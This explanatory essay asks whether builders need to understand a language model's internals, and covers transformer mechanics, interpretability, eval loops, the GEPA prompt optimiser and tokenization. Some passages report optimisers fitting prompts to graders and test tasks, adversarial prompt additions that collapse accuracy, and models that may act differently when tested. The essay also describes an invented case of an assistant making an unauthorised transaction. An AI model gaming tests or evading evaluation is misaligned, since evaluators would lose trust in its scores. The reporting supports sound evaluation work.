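# Do you need to understand a language model's internals to work well with it?

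## What is inside a language model, and what would it mean to understand it?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each entry in a fixed list of words and word fragments is to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding tools and many customer-service bots run on LLMs. A developer sets up a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure then changes the weights little by little until the program predicts a very large body of text well, so nobody writes the rules of the calculation by hand. Further training makes the program follow instructions.

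Most people who build products on LLMs never look at those numbers. They write instructions, try them on examples and change whatever fails. A smaller group, interpretability researchers, tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. That work is far from finished. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) begin *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, by acknowledging that the mechanisms behind most of what these models can do are unknown. The products still work well enough to sell. Whether their builders are missing anything depends on what goes on inside a model and what counts as understanding it.

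### From a prompt to an answer

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B the same question in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights, and anyone can download it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists its dimensions, so the sizes below are Llama's.

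The first step is to split the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replace each with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The splits don't always separate meaningful parts of a word. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

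The model then uses each token number to look up one row of a large table. The row is a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. The table alone contains about 524 million weights. At this stage, the vector for "Dallas" is the same in every sentence.

The vectors now go through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each part adds its result to what is already there. At any one token position, the vector after layer *i* is

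*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the output of attention, *m*ᵢ is the output of the MLP, and *r*₀ is the row from the table. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: the layers have no other way of passing results to each other.

Attention moves information from one token position to another. For a given position *i*, the model first computes a score against every position up to and including *i*, using two weight matrices made for the purpose. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares *A*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The output at position *i* is then

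*W*ₒ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *W*ᵥ *x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is the vector at position *j*, and *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ are two further weight matrices. In words, it is a weighted average of material from earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula has two separable halves, one settling where the information comes from and the other settling what gets copied. Each layer runs many of these operations, known as attention heads, side by side. In the Dallas prompt the prediction takes place at the last token, "is", which by itself is no help at all. Everything about Dallas, states and capitals has to arrive there through attention.

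The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function that pushes many of them towards zero, and uses a matrix multiplication to reduce the result back to 4,096. Each of the 14,336 intermediate values belongs to a "neuron", so the 32 layers have 458,752 neurons in total.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "is" into 128,000 scores, one for each token, called logits. Softmax converts them into probabilities:

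*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose "Austin" has a logit of 5, "Dallas" 3 and "Texas" 2, and the rest are too low to matter. Their probabilities are then about 84%, 11% and 4%. The software around the model chooses a token by taking the most probable one every time or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. This choice is called sampling, and it doesn't use the model's weights. The software then adds the token to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one. A page of output takes several hundred rounds.

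Keller and Eisenmann observe that people understand the hardware very well and can write down the exact sequence of matrix multiplications. But people cannot read off the procedure that training has left in the numbers. A reader who has followed every formula above still does not know why the model prefers Austin to Houston. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the methods of cognitive science to LLMs, says that computer scientists have created systems they do not understand.

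### Weights and activations

That account involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt until someone trains the model further. The activations (the running sums, attention shares and neuron values) are temporary values that the model computes from its weights for each input. A ten-token prompt produces about 1.3 million activations in Llama's running sums alone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, places activations among the most short-lived evidence because hardly anyone saves them.

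In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, likens a model's weights to a compiled program, the machine-readable file that remains when the source code is gone. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he likens the activations to the program's state while it runs and the architecture to the processor. Unlike a compiled program, a language model never had source code.

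The representation of Texas that matters for the Dallas prompt is a pattern in the model's activations, and it arises only when the model processes the prompt. The weights produce that pattern from the word "Dallas", and then produce "Austin" from the pattern. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the same distinction. It describes activations as representing information and weights as transforming it, and adds that most methods study one or the other. When researchers report that they have found a concept inside a model, they have usually been inspecting activations. People who debate how much builders should know sometimes speak of "weight-level representations", which confuses weights with activations. The mistake is understandable, since Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines mechanistic interpretability as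 reverse engineering networks "from the learned weights".

Inspecting the weights directly is harder, partly for mathematical reasons. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate all the vectors in the residual stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same output. So no single number in one of these vectors has a meaning of its own. One can also split a weight matrix into simpler pieces in many ways, and Cao and colleagues note that the matrix alone does not determine which pieces correspond to something the model does.

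Researchers have still made progress. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a paper mostly from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split a model's matrices into small components and look for the few needed to reproduce its output on a given input. Their model has four layers and 67 million weights, less than a hundredth of Llama's count. Cao and colleagues applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model of Llama's size, though their main comparison on that model covers a single weight matrix. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, but in models whose training forces most weights to zero. In ordinary models, individual weights do not correspond to recognisable functions. Bushnaq and colleagues judge that the field has learned a good deal about intermediate representations but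 little about how the weights compute with them.

### Four kinds of knowledge

"Understanding a model" can mean at least four things. Three come from the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which sorts evidence about a model's abilities into behavioural, representational and mechanistic levels. The fourth is operational knowledge, which is about models in general and requires no evidence about any particular one.

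Behavioural knowledge is knowing what a model tends to do with which inputs. For example, it includes how often the model names the right state capital for fifty different cities, and whether that rate falls when the question is reworded. Anyone who can send prompts can find this out. But one answer can have several causes. The model might answer "Austin" because it worked out the state first, or because it has in effect memorised a sentence from its training data. Van Duijn and colleagues accept that varying the test narrows the possibilities, but hold that the evidence remains indirect.

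Operational knowledge is knowing how developers build, train and run models of this kind. It includes knowing that the same prompt can give "Austin" on one run and "Dallas" on another because the software draws at random from the probabilities. The walk through the Dallas prompt above used only operational knowledge.

Representational knowledge is knowing what information a model's activations carry, and where. An example is knowing whether they carry "Texas" while the model processes the Dallas prompt, even though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers commonly test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task itself, and that information a probe can extract may not affect what the model does next.

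Mechanistic knowledge is knowing how a model's weights and components produce a behaviour, step by step. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. They suppressed the activity they had identified with Texas and put in activity taken from a prompt about Oakland, California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step is therefore real, but they also found a shortcut operating alongside it, so both explanations of "Austin" were partly right. When Arora and colleagues suppressed just two "Texas" neurons in Llama, the model named capitals of other states.

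Such results are the best available evidence of how a model does something, but they are hard to get. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The results also fall somewhat short of the definition. Van Duijn and colleagues count an experiment as mechanistic if changing the internals changes the behaviour, and the Sacramento swap meets that standard without showing how the weights turned "Dallas" into "Texas". For every ability the textbook surveys, most of the evidence is behavioural. For agents, meaning models that take actions through software tools, representational and mechanistic evidence is mostly missing.

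The four don't build on one another in order. A researcher could trace the Dallas answer neuron by neuron and still not know how often the model gets capitals right, which for many purposes is more useful to know.

### Who can see what

A person's access to a model limits which of these kinds of knowledge they can acquire first-hand. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives the usual definitions, which are borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets a person design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (how much the output would change if a given weight or activation changed slightly) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). Grey-box access is in between and might include token probabilities or some of the activations.

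The term "grey-box" is ambiguous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for a firm that has the logs, prompts and document store of its own application but cannot see inside the model. It is safer to classify methods as black-box or white-box. A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out, while a white-box method reads or changes weights, activations or gradients. Fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly into either category. It changes the weights, but the person doing it supplies examples and doesn't need to look at the weights.

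Customers of a closed model, which its developer runs on its own servers and rents out over the internet, have black-box access, occasionally with token probabilities. People who download open weights can inspect and alter everything in the model, but they often lack its training data. The developer's own staff can in principle access both the model and the data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access and give them only days to do the work. Two evaluators, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

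Having access to a model's weights also doesn't mean that anyone studies them. A company that runs Llama on its own machines has every weight on disk but may know no more about the model's internals than a customer of a closed model does.

### Four jobs

"Working with LLMs" covers jobs with different standards of success. The simplest is using a model, which means typing a request and judging the reply. The user succeeds if the reply serves its purpose. Ideally, the user can also tell which replies need checking.

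Building an application means making a model work for other people, on inputs the builder has not seen. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as an LLM plus a "harness", the code that assembles prompts, calls tools, keeps track of state and processes the answers. The builder controls the harness but often has no control over the model. An application succeeds if it does its task often enough, at a tolerable cost and speed. Builders measure this with evals, sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Eeftink - van Leemput's (2025) guide for programmers, *What LLMs Actually Do (and What They Don't)*, says readers can start building without knowing how LLMs work, but that a basic grasp of the mechanics helps them judge what the models are good at. This is a modest case for operational knowledge, and it leaves open whether examining activations would ever help a builder.

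People who train models range from laboratories that start from scratch to small teams that fine-tune someone else's model. They succeed if the finished model behaves as intended on inputs outside the training data, without getting worse at other things. They can check this with evals. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that understanding the weights would also let people make precise edits with predictable effects and forecast how a model will behave on data unlike the data it was studied on.

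An auditor has to reach a correct verdict about a model, before its release or after an accident. Charnock and colleagues name the two ways an auditor can fail. In a false negative, the evaluators miss a dangerous capability, and in a false positive, they overestimate the danger. A builder can list the inputs that matter and test those, but an auditor may have to vouch for how the model behaves on inputs that nobody has tried.

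Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the after-the-fact version with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can go through its logs and replay the parts of the system that it controls. The company that made the model can test whether poisoned training examples caused the behaviour. They argue that a regulator who sees only the outputs has to infer the cause and will reach a less certain conclusion than either company.

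## How do people build reliable applications without looking inside the model?

People who build applications mostly rely on knowing how a model behaves. In June 2023, the developer swyx argued in Latent Space's *The Rise of the AI Engineer* that this knowledge was enough to support a profession. He wrote that tasks that took a research team five years in 2013 now took a spare afternoon and the documentation for an API (the interface programs use to send requests to a model). For shipping products, he wrote, "you want engineers, not researchers". He thought beginners didn't need to read the paper behind the LLM architecture, just as drivers didn't need the schematics of a Ford Model T.

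Two of swyx's reasons still matter. The laboratories have already done the research and sell access to the resulting models. The makers also don't fully know what their models can do, so anyone who spends enough time with one may find uses they missed. The essay also advertised a conference for AI engineers. swyx acknowledged that knowing the fundamentals helps people find new ideas and ways to improve efficiency.

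Practitioners now talk less about time spent with a model and more about measurement. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) calls a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and systems whose developers just hope they work. He quotes Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evals with Shreya Shankar, as saying that they spent 60–80% of their projects' development time on error analysis and evaluation.

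Perhaps the best evidence that people can build reliable applications without looking inside the model comes from Anthropic, which has every weight and activation of its own models and employs researchers to study them. Yet its engineers' January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends test cases, transcripts, monitoring and user feedback, and none of its advice requires looking inside a model. Anthropic uses the same methods on its own programming assistant, Claude Code. These methods directly measure whether an application does its job. Someone with an explanation of the model's internals would still have to use it to predict how the application will perform, and then test the prediction.

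### The working loop

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers questions about refunds and can issue refunds. The builder starts by reading logs of real conversations, writing free-form notes on whatever went wrong, and sorting the notes into types of failure, as Husain and Shankar (2025) describe in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*. Husain (2026) warns in *Automating Error Analysis* against the common mistake of writing the scoring rules first, because rules written in advance cover only the failures that the builder has imagined. The shop's logs might show that the assistant quotes last year's return window, or tells customers it has issued a refund when it hasn't.

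The builder then turns these failures into an eval. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks, each clear enough that two experts would independently agree on whether the assistant had passed. Ordinary code can do some of the grading. For refunds, it should check the shop's database rather than rely on the assistant's message, which may be wrong. Tone needs judgement, so builders often have another LLM grade it and compare its verdicts with people's. The tasks should include refund requests that the assistant should refuse, because otherwise an assistant that grants every request would get full marks.

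Tests can also check the steps an agent takes. In an example from Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, an agent is given a question about the weather in Mountain View and fails the test unless it calls the search tool, regardless of its answer. Anthropic advises against checking for a whole sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the test writer didn't expect.

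Next the builder changes the prompt, the material that the application looks up and adds to it, the tools or the model itself. The prompt is usually a template. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of how developers revise prompts in open-source software, reproduces one with fixed instructions and gaps for a user's question and search results. The software fills the gaps for each request, so a change to the wording affects every user.

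Rewording a prompt can't fix everything. If the shop's search keeps finding last year's policy, the builder needs to repair the search. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested the limits of prompt changes with several automatic methods of improving prompts. When they capped the model's output at 150 tokens, every method scored at the bottom of the scale. On 30 held-out questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, the model answered two or three correctly with each method. A second round with 100 questions also showed no clear gain. They conclude that a better prompt can correct misunderstood instructions and formats but can't supply missing knowledge.

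After the change, the builder runs the whole eval again, including cases that used to pass, since a fix for one failure often causes another. The builder also runs each case several times, because customers would notice an agent that works only some of the time. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only 0.75³ ≈ 42% of the time.

Once the new version is live, the builder monitors it and adds any new failures to the eval. Monitoring finds problems that invented test cases miss, but only after they have reached a user.

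Laurie Voss's workshop on evaluating agents (AI Engineer, 2026) adds checking the evaluators, a step that is easy to skip. Anthropic's account of testing its model Opus 4.5 shows why this matters. The model first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it didn't match "96.124991…". With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

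### Is the new prompt really better?

Say the shop's eval has grown to 200 cases. Prompt A gets 156 right (78%) and prompt B gets 170 (85%). The gap is 7 points, and the builder wants to know how much of it might be luck.

One way is to treat the results as two separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then

√[(0.78 × 0.22 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 200] ≈ 3.9 points

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.6 to 14.6. On this calculation B might be no better than A.

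But both prompts ran on the same 200 cases, and the builder can compare them case by case:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 150 | 6 |
| A wrong | 20 | 24 |

B fixed 20 cases and broke 6. Score each fixed case +1, each broken case −1 and the other 174 zero. The average is still 14/200, or 7 points, but the standard error is now

√[(26/200 − 0.07²) / 200] ≈ 2.5 points

so the interval runs from about 2.1 to 11.9. The evidence for B has become fairly good without a single extra test. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), who use paired tests in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give the reason. Some cases are much harder than others, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison.

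The width of the paired interval depends heavily on the number of cases. With the same proportions on 20 cases, it would run very roughly from −8 to 22. Anthropic defends small starting sets, arguing that early changes tend to have large effects. That seems right, but a team with 20 cases can't tell a modest improvement from none.

The interval also assumes that the builder tried only one new prompt. If someone tries *k* prompts on the same *n* cases and keeps the best, the winner will look better than A even when all of them are equally good. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the size of this illusory gain as

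(σ / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences. In the shop's example σ/√*n* is 2.5 points, so ten attempts would produce an apparent gain of about 5 points from luck alone. The formula overstates it somewhat: for ten independent attempts the exact figure is nearer 4. Either way, most of a 7-point lead could be luck. The usual protection is to set some cases aside and use them only once, on the final choice.

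This arithmetic doesn't show whether the six broken cases matter more than the twenty fixed ones. If B started paying refunds to the wrong people, for example, the shop should keep A.

### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Once an eval exists, software can run much of the loop. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced a widely studied example, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto). It starts with a simple prompt and two sets of cases, one for learning and one for choosing between prompts.

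1. GEPA scores the starting prompt on every case in the second set.
2. It picks a prompt to improve. A prompt is eligible if it has the best score so far on at least one case and no other prompt matches or beats it everywhere. Prompts that lead on more cases have a higher chance of selection.
3. It runs that prompt on a few learning cases and saves the model's written reasoning, its tool calls, the scores and any comments from the grader, such as an error message.
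4. An LLM reads all this, works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same few cases. If the score improves, it keeps the new prompt and scores it on the whole second set.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the best average on the second set.

GEPA's selection rule in step 2 keeps a prompt that has solved one awkward case even if its average score is poor. In a four-task comparison, this rule raised scores by 12 points, compared with 6 points for always improving the prompt with the best average.

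One of the starting prompts was only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice on finding what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. The page included an example of searching for the population of the whole Madeira archipelago when the first document covered only one parish. A person could have written this advice after reading enough failed attempts.

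Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on the open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts for each task, each a scored run of the system on one case.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
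| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average. Its lead was largest on tasks where a few sentences can describe a good method. GRPO scored higher on AIME, but only by about two of the test's 30 problems. GEPA probably needs fewer attempts because its LLM reads a full account of each one, while GRPO learns only from a single number per attempt. GEPA also works on closed models, and it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53 to 65.

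Later results are more mixed. Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 83% to 90% for one and from 85% to 91% for the other, but neither improved on HotpotQA. Yang and Li found no significant gain on three business tasks with the model qwen3.8-flash, but they usually held out only 20 cases, so they could have missed small gains. The starting prompt also matters. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) started from a hand-written prompt for a model that reviews another model's tool calls, and GEPA added 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures while making the prompt about four and a half times longer.

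It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from analysing failures. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested a much simpler method that repeatedly shows an LLM a few random examples, asks it for a prompt and scores the result, then keeps the best prompt. This matched GEPA's average on GPT-4.1 Mini with 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA stayed 6 points ahead on HotpotQA and Chen's method made up the difference on other tasks, so the equal average depends on the mix of tasks. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) keep the analysis but reduce the scoring, using quick checks to build a pool of 100 prompts and fully testing only 20 of them.

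Automatic methods can also tailor a prompt to the test. Yang and Li got a large gain from GEPA on a financial task with OpenAI's gpt-6. When they read the winning prompt, they found that GEPA had partly reconstructed the grader's rules from the feedback, and they attribute about a quarter of the gain to that. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) found a similar problem in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*. GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103, and some of those lines contained details of particular test tasks. When they added new tasks, the agent with the longer prompt passed 54.5%, against 56.8% for the original. The researchers work for a company with a rival product, and the drop may be a single attempt, since the percentages fit 22 tasks tried twice each. The test details in the prompt are therefore better evidence of the problem than the score.

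GEPA's developers have extended the method beyond prompts. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply it to any text that a program can score, including code and the design of whole agents. A redesigned agent raised a Gemini Flash model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, from 32.5% to 89.5%. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent runs the search itself and keeps notes on what has helped. It once chose a prompt it had never validated over the one with the best validation score. On 150 test cases, the chosen prompt scored 52.0% and the other scored 49.3%. The difference is four cases, which is weak evidence that the agent's judgement was better than the validation scores.

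### What developers believe about their models

Builders need some idea of how the model will react to decide what to try next. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers for *Prompts Are Programs Too!*. The developers described a cycle in which they guessed how the model would handle the task, wrote a prompt, looked at the output, formed a new belief about the model and revised the prompt, often by adding a rule. One developer asked the model to explain code so that a sixth grader could understand it, and the explanations were long. They became shorter when the developer added that sixth graders don't like reading.

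The developers' beliefs often conflicted. Nine put worked examples in their prompts to get better results, while three thought the model copied examples too closely. Both groups may have been right about their own models and tasks. Eleven said they weren't always confident in their understanding of the model, and even people who had written dozens of prompts had trouble forming a reliable one. "Nobody knows what's going on inside," said one developer. "It's a science of faith." Some developers found that official advice made no difference.

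Five of the developers asked the model to explain its own output. They found this useful, although Liang and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations don't accurately reflect how a model reached its answer.

The interviews are from 2024 or earlier, the sample is small, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts. The study also didn't compare these developers with people who knew more about internals, so it can't show whether such knowledge would have helped. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) lists further difficulties from earlier studies, including measures of success that keep changing. But the interviews do show why practitioners rely so heavily on evals. Two developers who disagree about worked examples can run both versions on 200 cases and find out which works better for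 their application, even if neither can explain why.

### What the loop can't provide

An eval gives no assurance about inputs unlike the ones it contains. Even for similar inputs, the assurance is weaker than it looks. If the shop's assistant passed all 200 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% interval), which would mean 150 failures a day at 10,000 daily requests.

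Unfamiliar inputs can do far more damage. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would lower a model's score. One version, with a few bits of trivia such as the fact that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The model had mostly started copying the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. Nobody would have predicted this from the score on the clean prompt. A builder can add the case to the eval and move on, but that is less reassuring to an auditor, who also has to account for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

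The loop also doesn't reliably show why a model fails or succeeds. Arize, which sells evaluation software, gives an example in *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*. An Anthropic engineer named Buleandra was about to report a large improvement in a newer model when he read the transcripts and saw that the model tended to limit the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a fault in the test harness. Most of the improvement disappeared when he repaired the fault.

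Transcripts were enough there because the cause was in the harness. When the cause is in the model, a builder can only vary the input and watch what happens. The developers whom Liang and colleagues interviewed found it hard to trace a bad output to a particular part of the prompt, and often tried changes until the problem went away. Such a fix may work well, but a builder who doesn't know why it works will find it hard to predict when it will fail.

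A prompt that works on one model may stop working when the model changes. Liang and colleagues describe prompts as overfitted to the model they were written for. Some prompts do carry over, though. Those that Agrawal and colleagues developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Builders can't know in advance which prompts will carry over, but an eval lets them find out quickly. Anthropic says that teams with evals can move to a new model in days, while others need weeks of testing.

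That only helps if the builder knows the model has changed. Yang and Li found that commercial gateways (services that pass requests on to a model) sent some of their requests to a different model during outages without telling them. Yang and Li now check the model's name in every response and discard the result if it doesn't match the one they requested.

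## Which facts about how models work change what a builder does?

A builder who tests everything still has to choose what to test. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, argued in his August 2023 letter *The Hidden Value of Deep Technical Knowledge* that knowing how the technology works leads to better choices. He accepted that it is hard to know in advance how well a prompt will do. He thought prompts could still have surprising effects because LLMs, unlike GPS, were not yet a mature technology.

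Ng's main example compares a prompt that asks for the answer and then the reasoning with one that asks for the reasoning first. An LLM writes one token at a time, so the first prompt makes it guess and then justify the guess, while the second lets it use the reasoning to reach the answer. Ng added that knowing about tokenizers and long inputs had affected how he used models that week, though he didn't explain how.

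Ng argued for operational knowledge. He recommended going "one or two layers deeper than the API documentation" and thought users could skip subjects such as how GPUs allocate their work. Goedecke, a software engineer, similarly tries to understand a system well enough to explain it to a smart junior engineer. Neither standard requires inspecting a model's weights. Ng expected developers with this knowledge to build better applications faster, but he gave no measurements, and his school teaches the subject.

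One can test his argument on particular facts. A fact is useful to a builder if it changes a decision they would otherwise get wrong, or get right only after a lot of trial and error.

### Tokens and letters

A model receives text as token numbers, so "strawberry" arrives as one or more numbers, not letters. The model has to learn each token's spelling from its training text. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B could spell 94% of single tokens, while Amber-6.7B could spell only 59%. Later letters in a token were harder than earlier ones.

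A wrong answer to "How many r's are in strawberry?" is the best-known error blamed on tokenization. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) found that GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time but located its first appearance only 65% of the time. Their analysis only partly supports the tokenization explanation. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with counting accuracy, whereas longer words and higher counts made errors more likely. However, GPT-4o was worse at locating letters inside longer tokens.

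Tokenization doesn't cause every miscount. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted items more accurately in lists of random strings than in the comparison lists, although each random string took about four times as many tokens.

Large reasoning models often avoid the problem by spelling a word out before they answer. *SubTokenTest* (2026) found that this can take tens or hundreds of times as many tokens, and that o4-mini's accuracy fell sharply on its low-effort setting. But none of the 11 combinations of model and reasoning mode tested in *SyntaxBench* (2026) solved the task of extracting part of a string by its position.

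Rare tokens cause a different problem. Developers fix the tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, and some entries then appear so seldom in the training text that the model learns little about them. Researchers call the ones that cause strange behaviour "glitch tokens". *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome". A model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome".

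Tang and colleagues asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters in every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one test on about 12% of its tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B on about 17%. Those figures include ordinary spelling mistakes, so they overstate how many tokens the models fail to recognise. Their repair replaces each glitch token with an equivalent sequence of normal tokens before the input reaches the model, without changing the weights. It fixed 85% of glitch tokens across ten models, 14 percentage points more than the best rival method.

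The shop's assistant should use ordinary code to count characters or extract part of an order number. The builder should test unusual product names, and could rename or describe any that confuse the model. The builder also shouldn't compare two companies' models by price per token alone, because the same text can take more tokens in one model than in another. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok.

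A builder can predict most of this from a description of the tokenizer and use behavioural tests to find out how serious it is. Inspecting the model's internals can help explain why it happens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models that did little better than chance at choosing between counts of one, two and three. The researchers could use probes to recover the right count from the models' activations, but parts of the last layers lowered the right count's score and favoured a wrong one.

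*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) shows why such probes need careful controls. A word that contains the same letter three times is usually long, so a probe can guess the count from the length. After removing this and other clues, the researchers could still read the count better than chance in at least 14 of 16 models. Missing information therefore doesn't fully explain models' failure to count letters. That may matter to someone who trains models, but the solution for an application builder is still to count letters with code.

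### Long inputs

Each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it reads, so every extra token competes with the rest for weight. This is a reason to expect trouble with long inputs, but it doesn't show where the trouble will appear or how bad it will be.

Liu and colleagues found the best-known symptom by testing how models behave. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), they moved the relevant information around within a long prompt. Models did best when it was near the beginning or the end, and accuracy fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, which are now very old. *The Cognitive Divergence* attributes the dip to a common way of encoding position that weakens the connection between distant tokens. This explains the advantage at the end of the prompt better than the advantage at the beginning.

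Later results vary with the task and the model. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested Claude on drug questions that each had one correct answer. It found no drop in accuracy for facts in the middle of the text, even with 97.5% of Claude's context window (the most text it can take in at once) full. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) found that older open models could retrieve a planted fact from anywhere in a text of up to 15,000 words, but they slowed down, with the delay for a 70-billion-weight Llama model rising by about 720%.

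Finding one fact in a long conversation is easier for a model than using everything in it. In *FronTalk* (2026), models built web pages over many rounds of instructions, often with more than 100,000 tokens of history. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed fairly well, but Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did much worse in later rounds. In a comparison using just 12 conversations, cutting the history improved Claude 4 Sonnet's results, even with a limit of only 10,000 tokens. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a builder shouldn't assume the latest ones have the same weaknesses.

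Knowing how attention works still helps a builder decide what to try. If the shop's assistant misses a rule in a 50-page policy, the builder could send only the relevant paragraph, or move the rule to the end. Someone who didn't know how attention works might keep rewording the rule. The builder still has to run the eval to find out which change helps a particular model.

### Reusing the start of a prompt

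To compute attention, a model calculates a "key" and a "value" for each token. It uses the key to calculate scores, and the value supplies the content that attention copies. Both depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 10,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same, so the server can store them and reuse them for the second prompt. Providers call this prompt caching. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token, or about 1.3 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens at the usual precision.

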